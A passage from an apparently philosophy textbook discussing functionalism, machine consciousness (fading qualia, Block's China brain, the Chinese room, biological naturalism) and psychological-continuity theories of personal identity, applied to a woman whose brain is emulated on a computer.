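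Lewis later made this relative to a population, so that pain in humans is one state and pain in Martians, who might have hydraulic systems where we have nerves, is another. A human and a Martian who are both in pain then share only the higher-level state that role functionalists call pain. Many functionalists think this gives up functionalism's main attraction, that creatures built differently from us could share our mental states. But it is hard for role functionalists to say what the higher-level property causes if C-fibre firing is enough to make Anna wince.

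Role functionalists can say that the computer's headache on Wednesday is the same kind of state as Anna's headache on Monday. On Lewis's view, it is a different state that deserves the same name, as long as the computer belongs to a population in which that state fills the role. If we counted the computer as a member of the human population, we would have to say that it is never in pain, since it has no C-fibres. Presumably Lewis would put it in a population of its own, but role functionalists don't need to decide which population it belongs to.

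### Vending machines and spirits

Putnam's early version of functionalism shows most clearly how little the definition requires of the material. He compared a mind to a machine whose whole operation can be set out in a table. The table says, for each state and each input, what the machine puts out and which state it goes into. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for a dime (ten cents) and also takes nickels (five cents):

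| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts a nickel | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a Coke, goes to S1 |
| Someone inserts a dime | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

S2 is in effect the state of having already received a nickel. The table defines it only by its connections to inputs, outputs and the other state, so anything with the right connections could be S2, including the position of a lever, the charge in a circuit or, as Block adds, something non-physical. Functionalists later stopped identifying mental states with entries in such a table, because the machine is in only one of these states at a time, while a person has many beliefs and feelings at once. But Lewis's definitions also leave open what a mental state is made of.

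This is called *multiple realisation*, and it involves more than different materials doing the same job. Wood and iron can be at the same temperature, but they then share a physical property, the average kinetic energy of their molecules. It is much harder to think of a physical property shared by every possible machine with this table and by nothing else. We will consider later how far this damages the theory that mental states are brain states.

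Putnam remarked in 1967 that his view was compatible with dualism, since a system made of a body and a soul could fit a machine table as well as any other. Fodor later listed human beings, calculating machines and disembodied spirits among the things that could have mental states if functionalism is true.

Disembodied spirits are harder to accommodate than the list suggests. Lewis's method replaces only the mental words, so "skin damage" and "brow-wrinkling" remain in the definition. A state of ectoplasm satisfies the toy definition if skin damage causes it and it causes a wrinkled brow. A ghost controlling a living body could have such a state, and this is roughly how Descartes thought of living people. But a ghost without a body has no skin to damage, so it can't satisfy the definition in this way.

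A functionalist could reply that what matters is what the state *would* cause. Block makes a similar point about machine tables, which describe what a system would do in any state, given any input. Someone who is completely paralysed can be in pain because her state would make her wince if her nerves were working. It is fairly clear what repairing her nerves would involve, but unclear what connection we should imagine for a spirit that was never attached to anything. An empirical functionalist might do better to describe inputs and outputs more abstractly, as signals entering and leaving the system, and let the ectoplasm have its own signals. So functionalism allows a mind made of ectoplasm, but a functionalist who wants to include a spirit without a body has to loosen the definition of inputs and outputs.

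All functionalists can accept two of the three senses of "without a body". They can accept non-biological survival, as far as the mind is concerned, because a computer could have states that fill the roles, although an empirical functionalist may require a much closer match. They can also accept non-physical realisation, subject to the reservation about inputs and outputs. A realiser functionalist will add that the ectoplasm cannot have the very state that was Anna's pain on Monday, because that state was C-fibre firing.

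No version of functionalism allows an unrealised mind. Whether pain is the property of having some state that fills a role or the state that fills it, there is no pain where nothing fills the role. For an analytic functionalist, unrealised pain contradicts what "pain" means, and Goff later uses this consequence against the theory. An empirical functionalist can say that unrealised pain is like water without hydrogen, conceivable but impossible.

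So far we have seen what a mind could be made of if functionalism is true. There is also an argument for conscious computers that does not begin by assuming functionalism.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache, *qualia*. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that two systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail, have the same qualia whatever they are made of. He defines functional organisation as how many components a system has, what states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. The description is detailed enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, that probably means describing it neuron by neuron.

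Chalmers supposes that he is wrong, and that there could therefore be a silicon system, Robot, with exactly his organisation and no experience at all. We can imagine a series of intermediate systems between him and Robot. In the first, surgeons have replaced one of his neurons with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same signals. In the next, they have also replaced a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can communicate digitally. By the end no neurons are left, but every system in the series behaves as he would.

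In the thought experiment, each of them has a headache and is at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms and a shouting crowd. Chalmers is vividly conscious and Robot is not conscious at all, so consciousness must be lost somewhere along the way. If it is lost suddenly, swapping a single neuron would switch off a whole field of experience, and the laws connecting brains to experience would contain a jump unlike any found elsewhere in nature.

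The alternative is that experience fades. A system called Joe, halfway between Chalmers and Robot, sees pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge in his head. Yet Joe has the same functional organisation as Chalmers, so he talks about the vivid uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache. If functional organisation determines belief, he also believes what he says. Joe is then awake, rational and paying attention, but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. We know of no one like this, and Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience has not faded, in which case Robot is conscious too.

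John Searle imagined the replacement of neurons with chips differently. The patient realises with horror that he is going blind and tries to say so, but he hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could constitute this realisation, because the remaining neurons are doing what they did before and Searle does not think the chips are producing new beliefs.

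In a companion argument, Chalmers asks whether the silicon system might have *different* experiences, say blue where he has red. If so, and we divide the series into ten steps, two neighbouring systems must differ noticeably in experience although at most a tenth of their parts differ. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in Chalmers's head, next to the original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change his experience from red to blue and back, and he would notice nothing. Chalmers keeps the replaced portion small because someone might say that switching half a brain creates a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare.

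Block has objected that the fading argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, experience will change as the neurons are replaced, and a person's experience can change without their noticing. He also doubts that Joe is in good working order, since the mechanism by which people normally know about their experiences is producing false reports in Joe. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his organisation is intact, but whether organisation is all that matters is what is in dispute. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, thinks this objection exposes a real gap in the argument, though he would not be surprised if someone repaired it, because there is obviously something bizarre about Joe.

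Mogensen himself denies that Joe has faded experiences at all. Suppose people replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, suppose that the vivid experience of the game *is* a certain pattern of brain activity. The pattern stays the same throughout the series, but it becomes unclear whether it is still *brain* activity. So it is indeterminate whether Joe is having the vivid experience, but he is definitely not having a paler one. The series therefore never includes a conscious person who is mistaken about a pink uniform.

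This response requires two controversial assumptions. The first is that there can be borderline cases of being conscious at all, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe. The second is that the parts of a pattern are conscious only because the whole is. Without this second assumption, the surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first, leaving a man who could hear the crowd and feel his headache but had no visual experience, yet was sure that he could see. Mogensen defends both assumptions. Chalmers's argument therefore does not refute the view that consciousness depends on brain tissue, but it limits what someone who holds that view can plausibly say about brains in which only some of the neurons have been replaced.

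If the argument succeeds, it gives the physicalist what she needs for the first step in Anna's case. It shows that a system with the right organisation would be conscious under the actual laws of nature, and whatever those laws allow is possible. But it does not show that consciousness *consists in* functional organisation. Chalmers says that his conclusion is compatible with property dualism, since a basic law of nature might connect organisation with experience. So a conscious computer would not in itself be evidence that the mind is physical.

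The argument so far covers a brain made of chips, one for each neuron, but Anna's computer runs a program. Chalmers extends it to this case by continuing the series. He imagines replacing the neurons with small people who pass signals to each other. These people then take over one another's tasks, keeping a written record of the state of each missing component, until one person is doing everything. A processor working through the data from Anna's scan does much the same job as that person. Two famous objections to functionalism start from similar systems.

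### Block's nation

Block imagines a body like yours whose head contains a crowd of little men instead of a brain. Signals from the sense organs turn on lights, and buttons send signals to the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state. Each man has one tiny job. For example, when light 17 comes on while the card shows G, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to M. Together the men carry out the machine table that describes you.

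In the better-known version, the population of China, then about a billion people, does the same work for an hour. The people communicate by two-way radio, satellites display the system's state, and the system controls an artificial body. The system is functionally equivalent to you, but Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be that system. His *absent qualia* argument is that, if there is not, the system can be in the state that a functionalist identifies with pain without feeling any pain.

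Some objections to the example fail. An hour is long enough for a system to have the relevant functional organisation, because that organisation includes what the system would do as well as what it does. Slowness should not matter either, since we can imagine people who seem almost motionless until we watch them on time-lapse film and see them holding a conversation.

Putnam, thinking of swarms of bees, had tried to exclude cases of this kind by stipulating that a creature that feels pain cannot consist of parts that could feel pain themselves. Block answers with a story about tiny people who imitate ordinary matter by flying spaceships the size of elementary particles. You settle in their part of the universe, and after several years of eating and breathing there, your body is made mostly of their ships. Your neurons work exactly as before, and it is hard to believe that you have stopped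 feeling pain, so a conscious being could have conscious parts.

The functionalist can also question how much evidence our sense of absurdity provides. Chalmers says it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. Block agrees that a brain is no more obviously suited to feeling than a crowd of little men. But he says each of us knows from her own case that a brain can feel, and we have no such knowledge about nations. We also can't infer pain from the nation's screams, because its designers built it to scream when we would.

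That last point applies less clearly to Anna's computer. Its makers meant it to behave like her, but they achieved this by copying the inner causes of her behaviour. When the computer complains of a headache, the complaint comes from a state that corresponds to the one behind Anna's complaints on Monday, though we can't tell whether that state hurts just from knowing it is a copy.

Shoemaker gave the most direct answer in a 1975 paper about Block and Fodor's earlier version of the objection. He argued that absent qualia are impossible, roughly as follows.

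1. Suppose a state could have all the causes and effects of pain without hurting.
2. One effect of pain is the belief that one is in a state that hurts. So this counterfeit pain would cause that belief too.
3. The belief would then arise in the same way whether or not anything hurt, and nobody could know by introspection that her own pains were genuine.
4. But we do know that our pains hurt. So there could not be a counterfeit of this kind.

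Block replied in 1980 that the third step does not follow. Even if a state that does not hurt would cause the same belief in some other creature, the hurting may still cause it in *us*. Similarly, a forged letter might have convinced me that my sister was in Rome, but if the letter I received was really from her, I may well know that she is there. Shoemaker's argument then depends on whether knowing about one's own pain requires being able to rule out every possible counterfeit. We do not require this in ordinary matters, but many people think that we know our own pain better than we know where our relatives are, and they will find Shoemaker's argument more persuasive.

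Shoemaker accepted a limit to his conclusion. He thought two people could have the same functional organisation and yet have red and green swapped in their experience. So even if he is right that the computer has experiences on Wednesday, his argument doesn't rule out that grass looks to it the way tomatoes looked to Anna.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle published an objection about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out other shapes following its rules, and passes them back. To the people outside, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what the questions or answers mean. Searle argues that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so if following the rules doesn't make him understand Chinese,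 no computer understands anything just by running a program.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including its rules and records, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. A functionalist can reply that there would then be two minds in one body, one that speaks English and another that speaks Chinese and knows nothing about the rulebook. Searle thought this was absurd. It is strange, but the man's ignorance does not show that it is false, because the English-speaking mind would have no access to the Chinese-speaking one.

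Chalmers agrees with this reply. He says we should not expect the person in the room to have the system's experiences, because that person only keeps the causal process going. His series of replacements also gives a separate reason to take seriously the idea that the system has experiences. If experience was still there when a billion people did the work, it is hard to see why it should disappear as they hand their jobs to one another. In Anna's case, the claim is that the whole running system remembers her childhood, not that the processor does.

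The contents of the rulebook also matter. A book that only paired questions with answers might produce good conversation, but a functionalist would not say that the system understood it, since functionalists define mental states partly by their effects on one another. Searle also discussed a stronger example, a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, perhaps using water pipes and valves. He denied that this system would understand Chinese either. But no single neuron in the speaker's brain understands Chinese, so the fact that no single pipe does is not enough to show that the whole system doesn't. Searle argued that brains have causal powers that a copy of their formal structure would lack. He did not say what those powers are, but more recent writers have tried to.

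### Does consciousness need living tissue?

Searle called his position *biological naturalism*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), uses the name for the claim that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He does not claim to have proved it, but he thinks we have been too quick to assume that the right computation would be enough for consciousness.

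Part of his case is that nobody could replace neurons with chips while keeping everything else the same. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by spreading freely through their membranes, and a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. There is also evidence that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. If chips cannot do all this, a brain with chips in it would work differently, and we would have no reason to expect its experience to stay the same.

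Seth also distinguishes simulating something from producing it. A computer that simulates a rainstorm does not get anything wet. Simulating a process is guaranteed to produce it only if the process is itself a computation, and he thinks that those who argue computers could be conscious have assumed, without showing it, that consciousness is a computation.

His positive argument begins with the theory that perception is a kind of prediction. The brain guesses at the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals do not match. Many of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain uses them mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that this is why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experiences mostly do not. Even single cells work to stay alive by constantly rebuilding the material they are made of, and computers do nothing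 like this. He argues that we cannot cleanly separate what a living thing does from what it is.

Block takes a narrower position in a recent article, "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2026), where he suggests that consciousness may depend on what fills the causal roles in our brains and not just on the roles. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) explains that he separates computational processes from the "subcomputational" processes that realise them. One candidate for what consciousness depends on is the chemical side of the brain's electrochemical signalling, which allows neurons to inhibit one another. But Block acknowledges that some purely electrical connections inhibit neurons too. He also expects functionalists to say that the underlying processes are themselves computational. He answers that if we keep going to lower levels, we must eventually reach something that is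 not computation, unless the universe is made of information.

Functionalists can accept that last point, since they have never denied that something has to fill the roles. They claim that it doesn't matter what fills them, and Block needs evidence that it does.

The rainstorm comparison has a similar weakness. A participant in the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. So we need to know whether having a mind is more like adding or raining, and we can't settle that from either example. The answer may differ from one part of the mind to another. Seth allows that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence could be real intelligence, because intelligence is mostly about what a system does. On that view, Anna's computer might plan, argue and tell her stories without feeling anything. Someone who accepts this would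 have to decide whether memory and character without experience could be enough for Anna to survive.

Functionalists instead answer that if nitric oxide and metabolism affect how the brain works, they belong in the description of its functional organisation, and a proper duplicate would have to reproduce their effects. Chalmers says much the same about glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell. If silicon cannot reproduce these effects, no silicon system has our organisation, and his principle does not apply to it. One form of Seth's view agrees with functionalism that consciousness depends on functional properties, but holds that only living systems can have the relevant ones.

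It is also unclear whether the properties on Seth's list are unique to living things. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of them might not be. Seth himself leaves room for living systems that are not based on carbon, and says that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things.

The practical obstacles may stop someone from building a conscious machine. Seth adds that we can learn little about our world by imagining things that its laws rule out. But the physicalist answering Descartes needs only a possible world, perhaps with slightly different laws, where chips can do everything that neurons do.

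To block the first step completely, a biological naturalist must make the stronger claim that consciousness is a kind of activity in living tissue, as water is H2O. Mogensen describes a theory of this form. Since identities are necessary, it would follow that no lifeless computer is conscious in any possible world and that a mind made of ectoplasm is impossible. But even this theory would not imply that Anna needs the body that burned on Tuesday to survive. Surgeons might grow her a new brain or, if life does not require carbon, build her a living one out of something else.

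## Memory and psychological continuity as survival

Suppose that on Wednesday the computer has a mind. The physicalist still has to show that the mind is Anna's, and the reason for thinking it is goes back to John Locke. In the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), Locke imagined that a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body just after the cobbler's soul has left it, bringing the prince's consciousness of his past life. The man who wakes up in the cobbler's bed remembers the palace and has no memory of mending shoes. Locke thought everyone could see that he is the same person as the prince and should answer only for what the prince did. But Locke did not consider him the same man, because by "man" he meant a living human body, and this body is the cobbler's.

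Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". He concluded that sameness of consciousness makes someone the same person. According to Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self*, Locke used "self" for such a being from its own point of view and "person" for the same being from the public point of view of law and morality, so the story of the prince is partly about whom to hold responsible.

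Although a soul moves in the story, Locke did not think it makes the man the prince. He allowed that one consciousness might pass from one soul to another, and that the person would go with it. He also thought a man might have the soul that once belonged to Nestor, a Greek hero at Troy, and still not be Nestor if he was not conscious of anything Nestor did. So a physicalist can accept Locke's claim without accepting souls. In Anna's case, the recording has the same role as the prince's soul.

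### The general who forgot his boyhood

Most readers have taken Locke's "consciousness" of the past to mean memory, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is uncertain whether he held the view usually attributed to him. On that view, the *memory criterion*, a person at one time and a person at another are the same person if and only if one can remember an experience the other has.

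In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described a brave officer who had been flogged at school for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy standard in his first campaign, and became a general late in life. When he took the standard, he remembered the flogging. As a general, he remembered taking the standard but had forgotten the flogging. If we add that the general had also forgotten everything else about his boyhood, the memory criterion leads to a contradiction.

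1. The officer remembers the flogging, so the officer is the boy.
2. The general remembers taking the standard, so the general is the officer.
3. If the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy.
4. The general remembers nothing that the boy experienced, so the general is not the boy.

The third line relies on the fact that identity is *transitive*: if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Memory is not transitive, because someone can remember a time when he remembered something he has since forgotten.

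The usual repair is to count indirect links as well. The general can remember experiences the officer had when the officer could remember the boy's. An overlapping chain of memories therefore connects the general to the boy, and the criterion now counts them as one person.

Chains of memories still leave gaps. Anna can never recall anything from last night's dreamless sleep, so no chain of memories connects her to the woman who was asleep in her bed, and the memory criterion implies that the woman was someone else. Sydney Shoemaker avoided this absurd result by counting other causal links besides memory. While Anna was asleep she still believed that Paris is in France, and she believes it this morning because she believed it then. Intentions and character traits persist through the night in the same way. Modern versions of the "memory theory" therefore include these links as well as memory.

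### Remembering what someone else did

Bishop Joseph Butler had made a different objection in 1736. He thought it self-evident that consciousness of one's identity presupposes that identity and so cannot constitute it. The computer, for example, seems to remember Anna's tenth birthday, but if people can remember only their own experiences, it really remembers the birthday only if it is Anna. We therefore can't use its memories to find out whether it is Anna, because we would have to know this before we could call them memories.

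The charge affects only the claim that memory is *enough* for identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the claim that nobody could survive without being able to remember anything is not empty. But the physicalist needs memory, or something like it, to be enough for identity.

Shoemaker answered in 1970 with the idea of *quasi-memory*, which Derek Parfit later adopted. In Parfit's version, someone quasi-remembers a past experience if:

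1. she seems to remember having it;
2. someone did have it; and
3. her seeming to remember it depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that past experience.

The definition of quasi-memory does not require the person who seems to remember an experience to be the person who had it. Parfit imagined that surgeons copy some of a man's memory traces into the brain of a woman called Jane. She wakes up seeming to remember Venice, where he has been and she has not. She quasi-remembers his visit. On this definition, ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences.

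The computer meets this test because it seems to remember the birthday, Anna experienced it, and the scan passed on the trace the birthday left in her brain. We can establish this without deciding who the computer is, and then ask whether enough such links would make it Anna. Parfit treated intentions the same way, since we normally speak of intending only our own actions.

John McDowell, among others, doubts that we can understand quasi-memory independently of ordinary memory, in which a past experience comes to mind as one's own. The circle may also return in the third condition. If "the right kind of way" meant the way a person's experiences produce *her own* later memories, we would again need to know whether the experience and the memory belonged to the same person. A defender of quasi-memory has to describe the causal route in other terms, for example as the survival or copying of a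 trace in the brain. That seems possible, but philosophers who accept this approach still disagree about which routes to allow.

### Parfit's definition

Parfit gave the best-known modern statement of the theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It has several parts.

- *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of particular direct psychological links. Remembering an experience is one such link, and so is carrying out an earlier intention or continuing to hold a belief.
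- *Strong connectedness* requires enough of these links. Parfit counted the links as enough if their number over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.
- *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

On the psychological continuity view, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched (the non-branching clause).

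Parfit had a reason to require more than one direct link. Jane has one such link to the man who went to Venice, a memory of his holiday. If one link were enough to make a chain, that memory alone would make her psychologically continuous with him.

Suppose Anna has 1,000 memories, beliefs, intentions and traits, and every day she loses the ten oldest and gains ten new ones. Then 990 direct links connect her on any day to herself on the next. If other people change at the same rate, 990 is the usual daily number, and strong connectedness requires at least half that number, or 495.

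| Days after Monday | Direct links to Monday | Strongly connected to Monday? | Continuous with Monday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| 51 | 490 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 0 | No | Yes |

After 100 days, nothing that was in Anna's mind on Monday remains. But 500 links join Monday to day 50, and another 500 join day 50 to day 100. These form a chain of strong connections, so she is still the same person. Real people change far more slowly, but Reid's general is in the same position. Strong connectedness, like memory, is not transitive, but continuity is, because two chains joined end to end make a longer chain.

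The figure of one half is a stipulation. Parfit acknowledged that connectedness comes in degrees and that we cannot plausibly define exactly how much is enough. If a faulty scan preserved 495 of Anna's links, the computer would be strongly connected to her, but with 494 it would not be. It is hard to believe that one forgotten telephone number could decide whether Anna survives. Parfit replied that in such cases, once we know how many links there are and what caused them, there is nothing further to discover, and asking whether the result is "really" Anna is asking how to describe it.

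The recording is missing some hours, so no chain runs forward from Tuesday's Anna to the computer, and we can ask whether she survives. Parfit discussed a similar real case, in which a sleeping pill makes a person forget the last part of the evening, though she was awake and talking at the time. Hardly anyone thinks the woman who was talking then has died by morning. A chain can run from her back to the earlier part of the evening, and from there forward to the next day. If we allow chains of this shape, Tuesday's Anna is continuous with the computer by way of Monday's. The comparison is imperfect, since the woman also wakes up with the same brain, and some philosophers think this is why she survives.

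### Must the brain come too?

Psychological-continuity theorists disagree about what counts as the right kind of cause. Olson (2015), in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, divides their theories into narrow and broad ones. Narrow views require some physical condition as well as psychological continuity. In the simplest version, the same brain, or enough of it, must carry the psychology from one time to the other. Broad views have no such condition. Parfit's 1984 list included a view that accepts any reliable cause and one that accepts any cause at all. We will use "broad" for the reliable-cause view.

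The broad and narrow views disagree about Shoemaker's brain-state transfer machine. On the broad view the person moves with her copied states, but on the narrow view she does not, because the machine destroys her mental capacities and creates new ones just like them. Olson adds that during the copying the information exists inside the machinery, but those capacities do not.

Anna's case is similar. The fire destroys her brain on Tuesday, and until Wednesday there is only a recording, which cannot think, remember or want anything. The computer that starts up on Wednesday contains no part of her brain and has not kept her capacities going. So Anna survives the scan only on the broad view, which the physicalist needs for the second step of her argument.

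In 2012 Parfit proposed a narrow view on which a future person is me if he is uniquely psychologically continuous with me because he has enough of my brain, and is not me if he has neither this continuity nor enough of my brain. In all other cases, Parfit wrote, there would be no answer to whether he is me. The computer has unique continuity but no brain tissue, so by this standard there would be no answer to whether it is Anna.

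Olson shows that Parfit's proposal contradicts itself. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of my brain into two heads, and one half is accidentally erased on the way. The patient who gets the intact half is uniquely continuous with me and has enough of my brain, so he is definitely me. The patient who gets the erased half is definitely not the first patient, so he is definitely not me. But he has enough of my brain, so the proposal implies that there is no answer to whether he is me. Olson tries several repairs and ends with what he calls the industry-standard narrow view, which requires the continuity to be "continuously physically realized" and forbids branching. On this view, Anna definitely died in the fire.

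Parfit's main argument for caring little about the cause of psychological continuity was a comparison with artificial eyes. If a blind person received devices that gave her visual experiences as reliable and detailed as anyone's, it would be odd to complain that the experiences lacked their normal cause. We value sight for what it gives us, and Parfit thought the same of psychological continuity, whatever its cause.

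The comparison works well for showing whether the computer has something *worth* having, but it is less convincing as an argument about identity. New eyes are valuable to a patient who exists both before and after the operation, and the narrow theorist objects that no single person exists both before and after the fire. If a fire destroys a handwritten diary and someone has kept a transcript, only the text survives. A broad theorist in effect thinks of a person as more like the text than the diary.

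Even on a broad view, a convincing imitation of Anna need not be Anna. Suppose a company trains a language model on her diaries until it writes as she did. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call such a model a simulation, because it matches a person's output without reproducing the processes that produced it. An emulation would reproduce those processes at some chosen level of detail. If we asked about a childhood event that the diaries leave out, the language model would most likely invent an answer, while an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. Anna's mental life helped to cause the diaries, and through them the model, but neither preserves most of it. The computer in our story therefore has to be an emulation.

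### Replacing the brain gradually

The narrow view does not require Anna to remain made of living tissue. Suppose there is no fire, and surgeons instead replace her neurons with chips one at a time, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, while she stays awake and talking. At every moment some physical system sustains her capacity to think. If chips can support a mind, the standard narrow view implies that she survives all the operations. A stricter theorist who requires the same *brain* has to decide whether a brain can outlast all its original cells, as Swinburne's oak outlasts the matter of the sapling.

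| | Scan, fire and restart | Gradual replacement by chips |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's 2012 proposal | No answer | Depends on whether it is still the same brain |
| Industry-standard narrow view | Anna dies | Anna survives |
| Broad view | Anna survives | Anna survives |

So a narrow theorist can accept non-biological survival, though not for the Anna who died in the fire. Because the narrow view requires a *physical* realiser at every moment, it also rules out Anna's moving into ectoplasm. A broad theorist could allow this if the ectoplasm's states depended reliably enough on Anna's.

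It may seem arbitrary that one procedure kills Anna and the other does not, when both could end with exactly the same machine. Parfit made this point with two operations that replace a whole brain with healthy duplicates of its parts. In one, a surgeon replaces the brain a hundredth at a time. In the other, he removes the whole brain before inserting any duplicates. Parfit could not believe that so much depended on the order of the removals and insertions.

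A narrow theorist can reply that order often matters. Sailors at sea can replace every plank of their ship one at a time, because they always have a ship under them, but if they remove all the planks first, they have no ship left to repair. This example shows only that the two operations differ. Whether the difference determines survival depends on whether a person can stop and start again, and the broad and narrow views disagree about that.

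### Two machines

The broad view has another problem, because a program is easy to copy. Suppose that on Wednesday the engineers run Anna's program on two machines in different rooms. Anna's sister talks to one while the other works on a crossword. Both machines remember Anna's childhood and have her character as a result of the same scan.

1. The person in the first room is psychologically continuous with Anna, so she is Anna.
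2. The person in the second room is psychologically continuous with Anna, so she is Anna.
3. So the person in the first room is the person in the second room.
4. But there are two of them, and only one has been talking to Anna's sister.

Bernard Williams introduced this kind of objection in the 1950s, using the example of a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories. Williams argued that if this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time, and they cannot both be Guy Fawkes. He concluded that having matching memories is not enough to make Charles the same person as Fawkes, even if Robert never acquires them.

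Duplication is also a problem for narrow views. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. If they could transplant each hemisphere into a different empty head, both of the people who woke up would be continuous with the patient, and each would have enough of her brain. Requiring more than half of the brain would prevent duplicates, since two people cannot both have more than half of it. But a patient left with slightly less than half would then count as dead, even if she remembered her life well.

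Most psychological-continuity theorists respond with the non-branching clause. Since two people are continuous with Anna, neither is Anna, and she ceased to exist when her life divided. The clause is not circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because we can count the people in the two rooms without first knowing who either of them used to be.

The clause removes the contradiction but has some surprising results. Suppose the engineers start one machine on Wednesday and the other, in a different building, on Friday. Anna is alive in the first machine for two days, then stops existing when the second one starts, though the person in the first machine notices nothing. Or suppose the engineers start a machine on Monday evening, while Anna is walking home from the scanner. If copying her states is enough for psychological continuity, two people are now continuous with the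 woman who was scanned, so Anna has ceased to exist, although the scan did her no physical harm.

On the narrow view, the woman walking home is Anna, because the computer has not kept Anna's own capacities going. This is an advantage of the view. A broad theorist could try to match it by giving priority to whoever has the original brain, or to whichever machine starts first.

### The arbitrariness objection

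Swinburne argues that no adjustment of this sort will help. He says that any theory that makes identity depend on a relation such as continuity either allows several later people to be the same person as one earlier person, which is impossible, or makes a person's identity depend on what happens to someone else. Requiring the later person to be the only, the first or the closest continuer leads to the second problem, because each condition depends on which other continuers there are. Whether I win an election may depend on how many votes another candidate gets, but Swinburne finds it absurd that *who I am* should depend on anything like this.

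He accepts that identity can be arbitrary for clouds, countries and armies. For example, whether a later country is the same as an earlier one may well depend on what happened to the territory it lost. He thinks people are different because a person can want to survive an operation or the copying of their brain, and afterwards there must be a truth about whether they did, even if nobody can find out what it is.

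Some of the absurdity comes from the way he states the objection. Starting the second machine changes nothing in the character, memories or experiences of the person in the first. If "who I am" means these things, it does not depend on anyone else. But whether the person in the first machine is the woman who lay in the scanner does depend on the second machine. That is a fact about her history, and a thing's history can often depend on other things. Yet this fact is also supposed to determine whether Anna is alive, and it is hard to accept that engineers could end her life without touching anything in the room where she is.

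Swinburne takes the objection as a reason to believe in souls. If people had indivisible souls, at most one of the people in the two rooms could have Anna's soul, and whether either of them had it would not depend on the other's existence. This avoids both faults, but we would have no way of telling which room Anna was in, if either. The memory theorist can also ask, as Locke did about Nestor, why the person with Anna's soul should be Anna if all her memories went to someone else.

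### Parfit: identity is not what matters

Parfit accepted that the non-branching clause makes identity depend on trivial facts. He concluded that identity is less important than we think to what we care about when we want to survive.

1. If only the first machine runs, Anna's relation to the person in it contains everything that matters in survival.
2. Starting the second machine changes nothing in that relation, apart from its being unique.
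3. Whether a relation contains what matters cannot depend merely on whether Anna has the same relation to someone else.
4. So when both machines run, Anna's relation to the person in the first still contains everything that matters.
5. By the non-branching clause, the person in the first machine is then not Anna.
6. So a relation can contain everything that matters in survival without being identity.

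Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Most of us would see no reason to have one half of our brain transplanted and the other destroyed if both could be transplanted. According to the non-branching clause, someone who prefers to keep both halves prefers death. Parfit thought this preference was reasonable, and that it shows that what we cared about all along was psychological continuity and connectedness.

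Swinburne doubts that anyone can explain "survival" in Parfit's sense except as being the same person later. He says that people who hope to live after death will not be satisfied to learn that somebody very like them will live again. This underrates Parfit's view, which requires more than likeness. A woman who resembled Anna in every detail, but whose memories did not come from Anna's life, would not give Anna what matters. Still, Swinburne is right that many people want more than a successor who remembers their lives. Parfit agreed, but he thought this desire rested on a mistaken belief that a person is something beyond her body, her experiences and the links between them.

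Parfit's reply helps the physicalist against Descartes in only one way. If identity is not very important, it is less disturbing that identity depends on a button in another building, so she can keep the non-branching clause more comfortably. But she needs to show that Anna *herself* could exist without her body, not just that Anna could have an excellent successor. So she still has to defend the clause as part of the correct account of identity, or find another way to deal with duplicates.

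### Lewis: there were two people all along

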